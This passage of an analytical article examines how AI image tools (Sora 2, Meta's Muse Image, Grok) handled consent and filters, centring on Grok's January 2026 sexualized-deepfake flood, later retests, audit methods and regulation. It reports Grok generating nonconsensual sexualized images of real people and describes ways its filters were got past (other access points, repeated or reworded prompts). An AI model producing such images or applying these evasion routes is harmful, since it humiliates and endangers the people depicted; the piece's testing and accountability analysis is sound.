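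SAG-AFTRA had asked for an opt-in, but Meta went further and removed the feature altogether. An opt-in would have kept it for the people who enjoy being depicted. *Forgiveness Before Permission*, an article from the University of Miami Law Review, describes how the boxer and influencer Jake Paul made his Sora cameo public and drew over a billion views in six days. Paul had more to gain than most people because he was an investor in OpenAI, but his case suggests that some people might have opted in.

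### Could the companies have known?

Altman attributed the change to what OpenAI had learned from the launch. He told reporters that people had responded differently once they saw real videos, and that "it felt more different to images than people expected". OpenAI had also expected to control how fast the app grew, but it became popular too quickly.

For cameos, this is believable. Altman had assumed that people would either make their likeness public or keep it private, but many wanted something in between, such as letting anyone use their cameo as long as it didn't say offensive things. Few people could have told OpenAI this in advance, because almost nobody had let strangers use a realistic copy of them before. OpenAI responded within days by letting users attach written instructions, for example not to put them in videos with political commentary.

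The studios' objection was different because it didn't depend on what users made. Warner Bros. Discovery rejected the duty to opt out itself. OpenAI also had plenty of warning. Creative industries had largely opposed opt-outs for AI training data, and Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery had already sued the AI companies Midjourney and MiniMax over copyright. *How Sam Altman Played Hollywood* (Cho, 2025) reports that OpenAI's talks with one major agency were contentious even before the launch. On launch day, the Stanford law professor Mark Lemley warned that OpenAI was exposing itself to lawsuits (*OpenAI launches Sora 2*, The Economic Times, 2025).

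The Decoder thought it unlikely that OpenAI was caught off guard, given the earlier dispute over pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli. Statements by OpenAI's own executives strongly support this view. Altman wrote that the company had spent a lot of time discussing the question before launch, and its general counsel, Che Chang, described a "thoughtful, deliberative process" that included consulting copyright owners before and after the release. OpenAI knew what the objection was, though it may have underestimated how loud it would be.

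That doesn't prove that OpenAI planned the reversal. The blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025) suspected that the company had staged the controversy to get more media coverage. Chang denied this in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Legal Chief Moves Nimbly When Copyright Backlash Hits* (2025), adding that he wouldn't have done a stunt that way. Competition and secrecy offer a simpler explanation. Shetty had said that OpenAI needed to keep up with competitors, and Newcomer reports that the company held few meetings with studios partly because it feared a leak. The law professor Kristelia García told NPR that being first to market was very valuable, while there might be "little legal downside" to waiting for someone to complain. She was discussing deepfakes of people, on which state laws vary. The legal risk was greater with copyrighted characters, so OpenAI's choice is harder to explain by fear of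 leaks alone.

Altman also offered a more general defense, which was that people ignore what OpenAI tells them about its technology until they can use it, so society can adapt to realistic fake video only by experiencing it. This argument has some merit, but it doesn't justify the opt-out, because a version of Sora limited to consenting people and original characters would have shown the public just as clearly how realistic fake video had become.

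Meta had even less reason to be surprised. In the joint statement of October 2025, SAG-AFTRA's president, Sean Astin, had called opt-in protocols "the only way to do business". Nine months later, Meta launched a feature with the opposite default, and the union raised the same objection. Outsiders may have had no chance to comment on the feature before its release, but Einbinder and the union were objecting to the default setting Meta had chosen, not to an unexpected use of the feature.

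Both companies could have learned much of this before launch by asking. Meta could have described the feature to a few hundred Instagram users and counted how many objected. OpenAI needed to ask only a handful of studios, and it probably already knew their answer.

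## Checking whether a tightened filter holds: Grok

When Meta withdrew its Instagram feature, anyone could confirm the change by trying to use it. A company's claim to have tightened a filter is harder to check, because one refusal shows only that the filter stopped one request. In January 2026, Elon Musk's social network X twice announced restrictions on Grok, the chatbot made by his company xAI, after people had used it to turn ordinary photographs of women and children into sexualized pictures. Tests over the next five months found that the restrictions worked in only some parts of the service.

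### From imaginary adults to real photographs

xAI's rules for Grok were already looser than its competitors'. Its image generator, Grok Imagine, came out in July 2025, according to MLT Aikins' *What the OPC’s Grok decision means for your organization*. It included a "spicy mode" that could make adult content, as Fortune (2026) describes. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* quotes Musk as saying that Grok was supposed to allow "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans", much as an R-rated film would. That rule protects real people only if the filter can tell them from imaginary ones, and a tool that edits photographs often starts with a real person.

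In late December 2025, Grok apparently began fulfilling large numbers of requests to alter pictures that other people had posted on X. When a user asked Grok's public account to change a photograph, the account posted the result publicly, and the person in the photograph had no say. A single request both made and published the picture, whereas people who make deepfakes elsewhere still have to find an audience.

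Interest jumped on December 31, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok's account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the next nine, about 14 times as many.

### How many of the pictures were sexualized

Several groups tried to measure the flood of sexualized images from Grok while it was happening or soon afterwards. The Paris nonprofit AI Forensics published *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) on January 5. *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh analyzed one day of the Grok account's output. Later that month, Conger and colleagues published one estimate by The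 New York Times and another by the Center for Countering Digital Hate.

| Count | Images examined | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | More than 20,000 | People in "minimal attire" | 53% of images |
| Oh | One day's posts | Sexually suggestive or undressing images | About 6,700 an hour, 85% of images |
| The New York Times | 525,000 from January 1 to 7 | Sexualized images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million in nine days |
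| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Random sample of 20,000 from December 29 to January 8 | Sexualized images of anyone | 65%, or about 3 million in 11 days |

The largest gap, between 1.8 million and 3 million, comes partly from what the two groups counted. The Times looked only for women and called its estimate conservative. It used one AI model to find images of women and another to judge whether the images were sexual, then reviewed a selection by hand. The Center included men and children, covered two more days, and counted anyone in underwear or swimwear as well as anyone in a sexual pose. AI Forensics' figures make the Times's lower share more believable. Of the people AI Forensics found in minimal attire, 81% presented as women, which gives a share of 43% (81% of 53%), close to the Times's 41%.

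Oh's hourly rate is harder to compare with the others. If 6,700 sexualized images were 85% of the hourly output, the account was posting about 7,900 images an hour. The Times's total averages about 20,000 an hour, so Oh must have measured a quieter day. Her rate over nine days gives only about 1.4 million sexualized images, despite her higher percentage. She also found that the five other leading sites for sexualized deepfakes averaged 79 new undressing images an hour. Her Grok count included merely suggestive images, so the ratio of Grok's undressing images to those sites' average may be lower than 85 to 1.

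Sampling error has little effect on the Center's overall estimate of 3 million sexualized images. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the 20,000 sampled images were sexualized. With a random sample that large, the 95% margin of error is less than one percentage point, or about 30,000 images.

The estimate for children is less certain because it depends on far fewer pictures. The Center found 101 sexualized images of children in its sample, about 0.5%, and applied that share to roughly 4.6 million images to estimate a total of more than 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a 95% range of about 19,000 to 28,000. Mistakes about age could matter as much. If the Center's method had mistaken one in 500 of the sexualized adults for children, about 26 of the 101 images would be wrongly counted. Any children it mistook for adults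 would make the true number higher.

AI Forensics' figure for young people measures something different. Google's Gemini model classified 2% of the images as showing someone who appeared to be 18 or younger. That figure includes 18-year-olds, who are adults, and young people in images that weren't sexualized.

None of these counts separates pictures made with the subject's consent from those made without it. Musk's bikini picture, for example, would probably count as sexualized under the Center's definition. The counts also leave out everything people made privately in Grok's app and on its website, so they don't measure the service's total output.

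The figures have become more alarming as people repeat them. Vergnolle (2026) cites at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*. The Center's figure was an estimate rather than a minimum, and its definition included children in swimwear, so the figure doesn't show how many images met a legal definition of abuse material.

Musk, by contrast, wrote hours before the second round of restrictions that he was not aware of any "naked underage images" from Grok: "Literally zero", TechSpot reports. Even if Grok had made no such pictures, the Center's estimate could still be right, because a picture could meet its definition without showing a naked child. Sexualized pictures of clothed children are also a serious failure.

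### What the January restrictions covered

On January 9, Grok's account announced that image generation and editing were "currently limited to paying subscribers". But according to TechSpot, the limit blocked free users only when they made requests in public replies to Grok. They could still edit images elsewhere on X, and nothing changed in the separate Grok app. The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026) also reports that non-subscribers could still digitally undress people.

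The case for a paywall is that the company has subscribers' payment details, so it can in theory identify those who misuse the tool. Henry Ajder, a British deepfake expert, told Nolan that people could easily give false information, and that identifying offenders afterwards did not meaningfully limit the model itself. The British prime minister's spokesperson said the change turned making unlawful images into "a premium service". Users had depicted Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, in explicit images. She said many of the accounts targeting her were already verified.

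These objections are sound, but the paywall did reduce harm. Conger and colleagues report that it significantly reduced the number of images Grok posted. Fewer people could use the public account, but those who still had access could make the same images there as before.

On January 14, X announced two restrictions on the images themselves, in a statement quoted in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026). X said it had stopped the Grok account from editing images of real people in revealing clothing for all users, including subscribers. It also said it would geoblock the generation of images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing wherever such images were illegal.

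| Where people used Grok | After January 9 | After January 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Public Grok account on X | Subscribers only | Subscribers only, with edits of real people into revealing clothing blocked everywhere |
| Grok chat inside X | Still open to free users | Revealing pictures of real people blocked where illegal |
| Grok's own app and website | No change | Outside the announced restrictions |

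X applied its geoblock in Britain, among other places, but the block depends on where the user is, not where the person in the picture lives. A user in a country without such a law could therefore still try to make a picture of a British woman, and it could humiliate her just as much.

Removing old pictures was a separate task from filtering new ones. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports the Center's finding that 29% of the sexualized images of children in its sample (about 29 of 101) were still accessible on January 15, a day after X announced its new filter.

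### Retests from January to June

In Britain, Grok now answered some requests with a message saying it couldn't generate that kind of image. A tester who stopped at the first refusal would have concluded that the filter held, but The Verge found that free accounts there could still digitally undress real women through X's mobile apps or websites, according to TechSpot.

The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* describes one of the most careful tests. Nine Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain uploaded fully clothed photographs of themselves and one another to the Grok chatbot and asked it to show the subjects in sexually provocative or humiliating poses. Grok produced such images for 45 of 55 requests (82%) between January 14 and 16, and for 29 of 43 (67%) on January 27 and 28.

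In 31 of the 45 successful requests from the first round, the reporters had warned Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 of the 45 they had said they would use the picture to degrade the person. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused identical or nearly identical requests, so a filter that recognized such requests was clearly possible.

The drop from 82% to 67% may not show any improvement. With so few requests, it could easily be due to chance, and X and xAI didn't answer questions about whether they had changed anything between the rounds. The reporters also couldn't always tell why a request had failed. Grok produced no sexualized image of the subject in 24 cases across both rounds, but it called the request inappropriate in only seven. In others it gave a generic error, didn't respond, or drew somebody else, so some of the apparent blocks may have been malfunctions.

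Reuters also found that Grok's public account had stopped producing the images in such large numbers. So the restrictions seem to have worked best on the public account, where X had said it would block such edits regardless of location. Some of the chatbot's pictures may not have been filter failures, since X hadn't announced a block on the private chatbot in places where the images were legal. The Verge's results in Britain are stronger evidence of a faulty filter, because X had said it was geoblocking such images there. Fixing a faulty filter requires better detection, while X could fix a missing one by applying its existing filter to the rest of the service.

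Even Grok's public account followed its new rule rather narrowly. Conger and colleagues found that it largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. A woman who objects to a stranger undressing her in an image would probably object to that too.

Desmarais (2026) reports in *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* that AI Forensics examined 2,000 user conversations on January 19 and found that an "overwhelming" majority depicted nudity or sexual activity. The researchers also found that users could avoid the restrictions by using other parts of the service. But the share of sexual conversations is weak evidence that the filter failed, because xAI permitted sexual pictures of imaginary adults. To judge the filter, we would need to know how many conversations showed real people without their consent, and Desmarais doesn't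 give that number.

Euronews tried one request of its own on January 20. Grok refused, with a message that xAI had blocked sexualized pictures of real people. The message adds little evidence beyond the refusal itself, because a chatbot can describe a restriction that doesn't work or omit one that does.

In early February, a male reporter for The Verge asked Grok to remove the clothes from photographs of himself. It did so in the Grok app, in the chat inside X and on the website, where he didn't need an account. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* suggests that the block may have been working for women by then. If so, xAI had fixed the failure that got the most attention but not a very similar one.

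The June evidence is mixed. According to IBTimes UK, a WIRED review of hundreds of public links on Grok's website found dozens of highly sexualized images and videos of real people, including celebrities and a politician, made without their consent. Some had appeared on X days earlier. The links disappeared after WIRED asked about them. ChatGPT, Meta AI and Claude refused WIRED's prompts, while Gemini refused one and produced a picture for another.

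No failure rate can be calculated from WIRED's review, because Grok keeps most creations private and the website didn't show when the public ones were made, so some could have been older than the latest filter. Researchers told WIRED that filters added since January appeared to have reduced the undressing of real people, and that fewer such pictures were appearing on X. The evidence suggests that xAI had made one common abuse harder but hadn't reliably stopped sexualized pictures of real people.

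### What a sound check would need

It takes many more tests to show that a filter holds than to show that it fails. The first 55 Reuters requests were enough to show that Grok would still sexualize a real person. To be 95% confident that a filter fails less than 5% of the time, a tester would need to see it block 59 violating requests in a row, and the result would apply only to the part of the service they tested.

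People could use Grok through at least four access points (the public account, the chat inside X, the app and the website), with free or paid accounts. Testing both account types at all four points in three countries would mean 24 combinations. At 59 requests per combination, each check would take 1,416 requests. Nine reporters would struggle to do that by hand, but it would be a modest job for a company or a regulator.

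Testers need paid accounts because, since January 9, free users who ask the public account for a picture have hit a paywall, whether or not the filter would have blocked the request. A check should include at least one country where X applies the geoblock and one where it doesn't, and testers in each should use photographs of people who live in the other.

An average across all 24 combinations would be misleading. If the filter blocks every violating request in 18 of them and none in the other six, the overall score is 75%, but anyone who finds one of the six can make whatever they like. A report should give the result for each access point and highlight the worst one. The average is still useful for estimating how much casual misuse a repair prevents, since many people won't try a second app after a refusal.

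Repeated attempts also raise the chance of getting past the filter. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of succeeding, someone who tries five times has a 41% chance of succeeding at least once. The Center for Countering Digital Hate allowed for this in its election tests by rewording failed prompts. A check of Grok should report both the result of the first attempt and the result after several.

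Testers also need to return on different dates with both old and new prompts. The old prompts show whether the filter has changed, and the new ones show whether the company has fixed the general problem or only the examples in the news. Testers should keep some prompts secret for the same reason. Microsoft's blocks in 2024 closely matched the phrases reporters had published, so a retest with only those phrases would have made its fix look much better than it was.

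Sexualized pictures of children are the most serious failure and the hardest for outsiders to test. Reuters tested only with photographs of its own adult reporters. A journalist who uploaded a child's photograph and got a sexualized picture back might have committed a crime. Much of the evidence that a filter protects children therefore has to come from the company's own records, checked by an auditor or regulator.

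None of these retests measured how often Grok refused acceptable edits. A fair check would pair each violating request with a harmless one that uses the same photograph. For example, the drama teacher might ask Grok to put her lead actor in a medieval cloak. The January rules don't forbid this edit, so refusing it would be an over-refusal.

IBTimes UK mentions complaints on Reddit and AI deepfake forums about Grok's tighter moderation. A complaint from someone who can no longer use Grok to undress a stranger in a photo is a sign that the filter is working, so these complaints don't show that Grok has become too strict.

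On January 14, Musk tried a much cheaper test by asking people on X whether anyone could "actually break Grok image moderation". A public challenge can turn up faults that a company's staff have missed. But it doesn't record how many attempts the filter blocked, so it can't measure how often the filter fails. It also invites strangers to produce the harmful pictures, and the people in the photographs they use may not have agreed to take part.

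The British media regulator Ofcom planned to have its researchers test X and Grok on X in February and March 2026, using accounts and devices that Ofcom controlled, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok*. This is closer to a proper check because it doesn't rely on the company's own claims. But two weeks before announcing the audit, Ofcom had decided that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in the case, according to Digital Policy Alert. An audit limited to X would miss Grok's separate app and website, where testers had found failures.

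Checking Grok from outside has become harder since January. While the pictures appeared in public replies, anyone with the right tools could count them. After X restricted the public account, the remaining misuse was more likely to happen in private, so a drop in visible pictures may partly reflect people moving elsewhere. Quartz made a similar point about the paywall, noting that it is easier for a company to claim success with a feature outsiders can't audit. In *Sexualized images on X*, Marsh, AlgorithmWatch's head of technology research, complains that X blocked the organization's research into AI-generated sexual images on the platform.

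### What the companies assessed beforehand

xAI had few people working on these risks. Vergnolle cites internal documents, reported by The Washington Post, which indicate that Grok's safety team consisted of two or three people for most of 2025. An outside estimate put the number of monthly users at 83.5 million by the end of that year. A small team can still apply a strict rule, since switching off edits of real people would take little staff time. It would have much more trouble running the kind of check described above after every update.

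xAI also finished its privacy assessment of Grok Imagine late. According to MLT Aikins, the company completed it in March 2026, eight months after the launch, and the Canadian privacy commissioner found that it "did not accurately reflect" the risks. By then, millions of pictures had shown what the risks were.

Vergnolle similarly argues that X should have assessed every version of Grok under the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks that their services create. According to Vergnolle, none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok. After examining the legal and technical links between X and xAI, Vergnolle concludes that each version of Grok is either part of X or a system related to it, although X could argue that Grok belongs to xAI.

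The argument is very strong for the public account, which made its pictures in response to posts on X and published them there. It is more open to dispute for the separate app and website. Ofcom's decision about xAI shows that regulators can treat the companies differently, though it concerned a British law. The earliest of the three reports can't have covered Grok Imagine, which didn't exist yet. But before X connected an image editor to a platform full of other people's photographs, it could have assessed the risk without knowing exactly how users would misuse the editor.

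Vergnolle also found that one report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material on X a "low risk item" because X considered its controls adequate. Most of the report's discussion of protecting minors dealt with age checks and young people's access to the platform. Those measures affect which users can see a picture, but they don't protect a child whose photograph an adult has uploaded.

Musk has put the responsibility on users, saying that anyone who makes illegal content with Grok will face the same consequences as someone who uploads it. Punishing users may deter some of them, but xAI chose which edits Grok would make, and its rivals' refusals show that it could have chosen differently. xAI answered several news organizations' questions with an automatic message calling them liars, so little is publicly known about how its filters work.

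### Where the cases stand

Canada has reached the clearest conclusion. In June 2026, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada announced that X and xAI had broken the country's privacy law by launching the tool without proper safeguards (*Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes*, 2026). In *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada on investigation into Grok chatbot* (2026), Commissioner Dufresne called the later measures encouraging but said they should have been in place from the start. His report, which IBTimes UK quotes, found that the companies had not "demonstrated the effectiveness of these safeguards".

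The companies disputed the findings, arguing that they had removed illegal content and limited what users could do, according to JURIST's *Canada privacy watchdog says Grok generates explicit deepfakes without users' valid consent* (2026). They also declined to suspend the tool while any safeguards were still missing, according to Narcity's *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law*. The commissioner can't order a suspension. But the companies promised him quarterly reports and independent audits, with evidence that the safeguards work, until they have fully resolved the problem. Those audits could supply the failure rates that journalists can't measure, if the auditors test every access point and the results become public.

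Ofcom opened its investigation of X on January 12 and had not issued a provisional finding by mid-October. *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) says Ofcom has narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and expects to publish another update this year. Ofcom also found that some accounts without age verification could see pornography on X, and X fixed this. That fault wasn't directly related to the reports about Grok, so the fix isn't evidence about Grok's filter. If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

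The European Commission opened its own investigation on January 26 and hadn't reached a decision by early December, when an EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect. Ireland's data protection authority is investigating whether X handled Europeans' personal data lawfully, and Britain's has opened a similar inquiry, according to Privacy International's *Collateral Damage*. Indonesia and Malaysia acted much faster, blocking Grok within days of each other in January. A national block protects people only from users in that country.

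California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, demanded on January 16 that xAI immediately stop the creation and distribution of these images. California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026) says the practices broke the state's civil laws. The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* reports that Bonta was still seeking confirmation a month later that they had stopped. Digital Policy Alert's *California Attorney General investigation into xAI* lists the case as under investigation, with the January letter as its latest step.

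St. Clair sued xAI in January. In March, plaintiffs filed a class action in a California federal court, alleging that users had also altered pictures of apparent minors. In May, Musk's rocket company SpaceX, which by then owned both X and xAI, told potential investors it had set aside $530 million for legal liabilities related to Grok. It also warned that Grok's more permissive modes carried a higher risk of "nonconsensual or exploitative imagery".

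## Working out why a company changed its filter

When X restricted Grok's edits of real people on January 14, 2026, sexualized pictures had been spreading for two weeks, and Ofcom had opened an investigation on January 12. Either could have prompted the change, as could a private warning from X's lawyers. Companies often give a reason for changing a filter, but they also care which reason people believe, so the stated reason may not be the real one.

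The table compares ten changes. Times run from the public trigger if there was a clear one, and otherwise from launch.

| Product | Launch setting | Trigger | Time to first change | Direction | Lever | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 2 (2022) | Testers asked not to share realistic faces | None known | Within 3 months of launch | Looser on sharing, stricter on uploads and public figures | Rules and filters | New safeguards |
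| Stable Diffusion 2.0 (2022) | Cut-off of 0.1 for training pictures | Complaints about the new version | Within weeks of launch | Looser | Training data | Too many false positives |
| Midjourney (2024) | Biden and Trump allowed | Report on election fakes | About 1 week | Stricter | Blocklist | The election |
| Microsoft Image Creator (2024) | "Pro-choice" allowed | Engineer's public letters | 2 days | Stricter | Blocklist | Possible breach of its AI guidelines |
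| Gemini (2024) | Pictures of people allowed | Absurd historical pictures | About 2 days | Stricter | Feature off | Inaccurate pictures |
| ChatGPT with GPT-4o (2025) | Adult public figures allowed | Refusals of permitted requests | Fix promised 2 days after launch, date unknown | Looser | Filters | Over-refusal |
| Sora 2 characters (2025) | Opt-out | Objections from studios and agencies | 3 days from launch | Stricter | Default | Lessons from the launch |
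| Grok (2026) | Edits of strangers' photographs allowed | Flood of sexualized pictures | 9 days | Stricter | Paywall, then filters | Local law, for the geoblock |
| Muse Image (2026) | Opt-out for public Instagram photographs | Objections from users and a union | 3 days from launch | Stricter | Feature off | It "missed the mark" |
| Google Earth (2026) | Realistic pictures of any place | Screenshots on social media | 1 day from launch | Stricter | Feature off | Apparent policy violations |

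### Timing, prior knowledge and rivals

Timing is most useful for ruling a cause out. The Motion Picture Association condemned Sora 2 on October 6, 2025, but Altman had announced the new policy on characters three days earlier, so the statement can't have caused the policy. Private complaints could have contributed, since OpenAI's talks with one large agency were contentious even before the launch. Timing is much weaker evidence for a cause. Midjourney blocked Biden and Trump a week after a damaging report, but it had been considering the ban since at least the previous month.

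It also helps to ask what the company already knew. Shane Jones had warned Microsoft internally about the faults in its image tool, but the blocks appeared only after his public letters, which suggests that knowing about the faults was not enough to make the company act.

Rivals provide a rough comparison group. In January 2026, ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused requests that Grok fulfilled, so Grok's weak filter was probably due at least partly to xAI's own choices.

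A company's stated reason is weaker evidence than these comparisons if the company would have given it anyway. Suppose there is an even chance that better safeguards were the main reason for a change. If 90% of companies that acted for that reason would credit their safeguards, and so would 80% of companies that acted for some other reason, the announcement raises the chance from 50% to only 53%. An embarrassing admission is stronger evidence. Sergey Brin, for example, blamed Gemini's failure on poor testing. If 30% of companies with poor testing would admit it, and only 3% of other companies would say the same, the admission would raise an even chance to 91%. These percentages are invented for illustration.

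### Changes nobody reports

The table leaves out every change that no outsider noticed. Greene and colleagues noticed that a company began blocking nearly all pictures of politicians two weeks before the 2024 election, but only because they sent it requests over 18 weeks. Quiet loosening is even harder to notice, because people rarely complain when a request works. The table's seven cases of tightening therefore don't show that companies tighten filters more often than they loosen them.

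Reporters also cover some incidents much more than others. A false picture of an American president makes news around the world, while a fake nude of a schoolgirl may get no coverage outside her town. The table includes American elections, Hollywood characters and a famous chatbot, but nothing from a company whose users mostly write in Hindi or Portuguese.

Even a well-documented change can have several causes. Publicity attracts regulators, whose investigations create more publicity. By the time a company acts, its lawyers, press office and engineers may all want the same change for different reasons, and the people who made the decision might disagree about which reason mattered most.

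### Better safeguards and users' complaints

Better filters explain some loosening, as with DALL·E 3's retrained classifier for sexual imagery, but not all of it. OpenAI also credited better filters when it restored face uploads in September 2022, but it didn't publish error rates. In March 2025, it relaxed its rule on hateful symbols before the filter was ready.

Users' complaints best explain why Stability AI loosened its data filter for Stable Diffusion 2.1. The company made the change within weeks and admitted that the earlier filter had removed too many images of people. OpenAI's Sam Altman also responded within two days when ChatGPT refused permitted requests. Both companies had a commercial reason to listen, because needless refusals annoy potential customers.

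Complaints about refusals don't always lead to fewer refusals. Many of Gemini's critics objected that it wouldn't draw white people, and Google responded by stopping it from drawing people at all. It was easier to stop the embarrassing pictures than to give those users what they wanted.

### Publicity and rights holders

Gemini is also evidence that publicity has an effect. Google's own staff had reportedly urged it to block pictures of people before launch, but it did so only after a public outcry. Similarly, dozens of sexualized images disappeared from Grok's website after WIRED asked about them.

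After bad publicity, a company may mainly fix the part of the problem that makes headlines. In the Center for Countering Digital Hate's February 2024 test, Midjourney failed as often on prompts about voting as on prompts about the candidates, but the ban it announced covered only the candidates. A fake photograph of dumped ballots could do as much damage as one of Trump in handcuffs, but it doesn't embarrass a particular person.

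Threats from rights holders were probably the main reason OpenAI changed how Sora 2 handles characters. OpenAI knew about the objection before launch, and it acted before the studios had made most of their public statements. A comparison with ChatGPT supports this explanation. When users made pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli in March 2025, OpenAI kept allowing studios' styles. Copying a character exposes a company to a much stronger copyright claim than imitating a style, and Sora's critics included companies that had already sued other AI developers. The two products also differ in other ways, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

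### Competition from less restricted tools

OpenAI's Varun Shetty gave unusually direct evidence that competition was a motive when he said that everyone else was allowing copyrighted characters and OpenAI had to keep up. Google's return to editing photographs of real people also followed the release of OpenAI's popular image tools.

But competition hasn't led the large providers to match the most permissive tools. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* counted more than 10 million visits in October 2025 to ten nudification websites, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. OpenAI and Google could have competed for some of that traffic but didn't. Competition seems to affect rules on celebrities, characters and ordinary photo editing, where a looser product attracts users without disgusting most of the others.

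xAI has claimed that stricter rules would cost it customers. When it challenged a Minnesota law against nudification, it told a federal court that changing Grok could lose it money and users. The judge found that xAI hadn't shown those losses were likely to happen soon, reports Ticong (2026), in *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok*. This doesn't prove that users wouldn't leave. It does mean that a company with every reason to produce evidence of such losses failed to persuade a court.

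### App stores and payment companies

Apple and Google could put a lot of pressure on an image generator by threatening to remove its app. Reports conflict on how strict the two companies are with dedicated nudification apps. Offlimits (2025), a Dutch organization, found none in either app store and concluded that the companies had apparently succeeded in banning them. Around the same time, Indicator reported that the leading nudification tools often had apps in these stores. Offlimits looked for apps aimed specifically at making nudes, so it may not have counted apps that advertised another purpose.

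Other large companies helped these websites find and serve users. Indicator found that Meta had run at least 9,156 advertisements for 11 nudification tools since September 10, 2025. Meta took money for these advertisements, though it wouldn't have let people make such pictures with its own generator. Six of ten leading sites let people log in with a Google account, and five used the internet services company Cloudflare.

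The European Commission requested information from Apple and Google on how their stores handle tools for non-consensual sexual content, according to SCL's *European Commission scrutinises child protection protocols under Digital Services Act*. Then, in December 2026, it sent formal requests about nudification tools to both companies and to Meta. If the stores tighten their rules in response, developers of general image generators may tighten their filters too.

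Payment companies have similar leverage over any generator that sells subscriptions. No company in the table gave a payment company or an app store as its reason, but a company might not want to reveal that its bank had told it what to block.

### Complaints of censorship

In March 2025, Jim Jordan, the Republican chair of the House Judiciary Committee, wrote to AI companies to ask whether the Biden administration had pressed them to censor their products. In the same month, OpenAI began allowing pictures of adult public figures and some uses of hateful symbols. The letters themselves probably don't explain the change, because OpenAI launched the new rules with thousands of test conversations and a detailed system card, which would have been hard to prepare in a few weeks.

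The political climate that produced the letters is harder to rule out as a cause. Conservatives had been accusing AI companies of bias since at least the Gemini affair, and a company that expected hostile questions from Congress had a reason to refuse fewer requests. But Joanne Jang gave other reasons for the change, and she expected it to draw criticism, so it also carried a political risk. Google allowed edits of real people later that year, which political pressure and competition could explain equally well.

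American politics may also affect enforcement abroad. Vergnolle writes that European regulators face intense pressure from the US administration to scale back enforcement of the Digital Services Act. If that pressure succeeds, companies would have less to fear from European law even though its text hadn't changed.

### The European ban

On December 2, 2026, the EU began to apply a ban on AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The ban, which the Brussels Times calls the "Grok amendment" (*EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect*, 2026), wasn't in the Commission's original proposal of November 2025. The Council, which represents national governments, added it in March 2026, and the European Parliament proposed its own version at the same time (Cuatrecasas, *Digital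 Omnibus on AI has been published*). So the ban can't have caused the January restrictions on Grok, although X may have feared that something like it was coming.

For adults, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) covers realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, made without explicit consent. The clause that deals with dedicated nudification apps bars providers from putting a system on the market if its intended purpose is to make such material.

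A second clause can apply to general image generators. It bans a system if its design or capabilities make prohibited pictures a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, unless the provider has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards that reliably prevent the pictures and correct observed or reported misuse.

According to the regulation's introduction, safeguards must be reasonable for the particular system. They are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent prohibited pictures or make them sufficiently unlikely. Possible safeguards include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering prompts and finished pictures. Because safeguards are judged against the state of the art, a rival's filter can become evidence against a provider. If Reuters repeated its January test in the EU with requests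 for prohibited images and only Grok produced them, xAI would struggle to argue that no better safeguards were available.

The ban doesn't cover everything that caused the outrage behind it. It excludes realistic pictures of partly undressed adults if no intimate parts are visible, so many of the bikini pictures that Grok made in January would be lawful under this provision, however humiliating they were. It also excludes cartoonish or physically impossible bodies, and edits that don't make an intimate picture more explicit, such as changing its background.

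Open-weight models will be harder to judge. A regulator could reasonably say that switching off Stable Diffusion's original picture checker isn't a significant technical modification. Corrective measures have to be reasonable for the way a system was released, and the regulation specifically mentions open-source releases, so it presumably wouldn't require a developer to recall files that people have already downloaded.

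The Next Web describes a related gap in Spaces, the small applications that people run on Hugging Face. AI Forensics audited them and found that only 3% moderated their own output. Banning one app does little if other apps can still use the same model. The EU's second clause might cover some of these applications, because it doesn't require them to advertise a sexual purpose, but someone would have to find them and identify the provider.

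The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. A single miss doesn't automatically break the law, because compliance depends on whether the safeguards are good enough. The ban therefore raises the cost of having a bad filter more than the cost of each miss. Once its safeguards clearly meet the standard, a provider gains little legal protection by also refusing harmless swimsuit edits. But until regulators or courts decide some cases, nobody knows exactly what the standard requires, so a cautious company may block more than it needs to.

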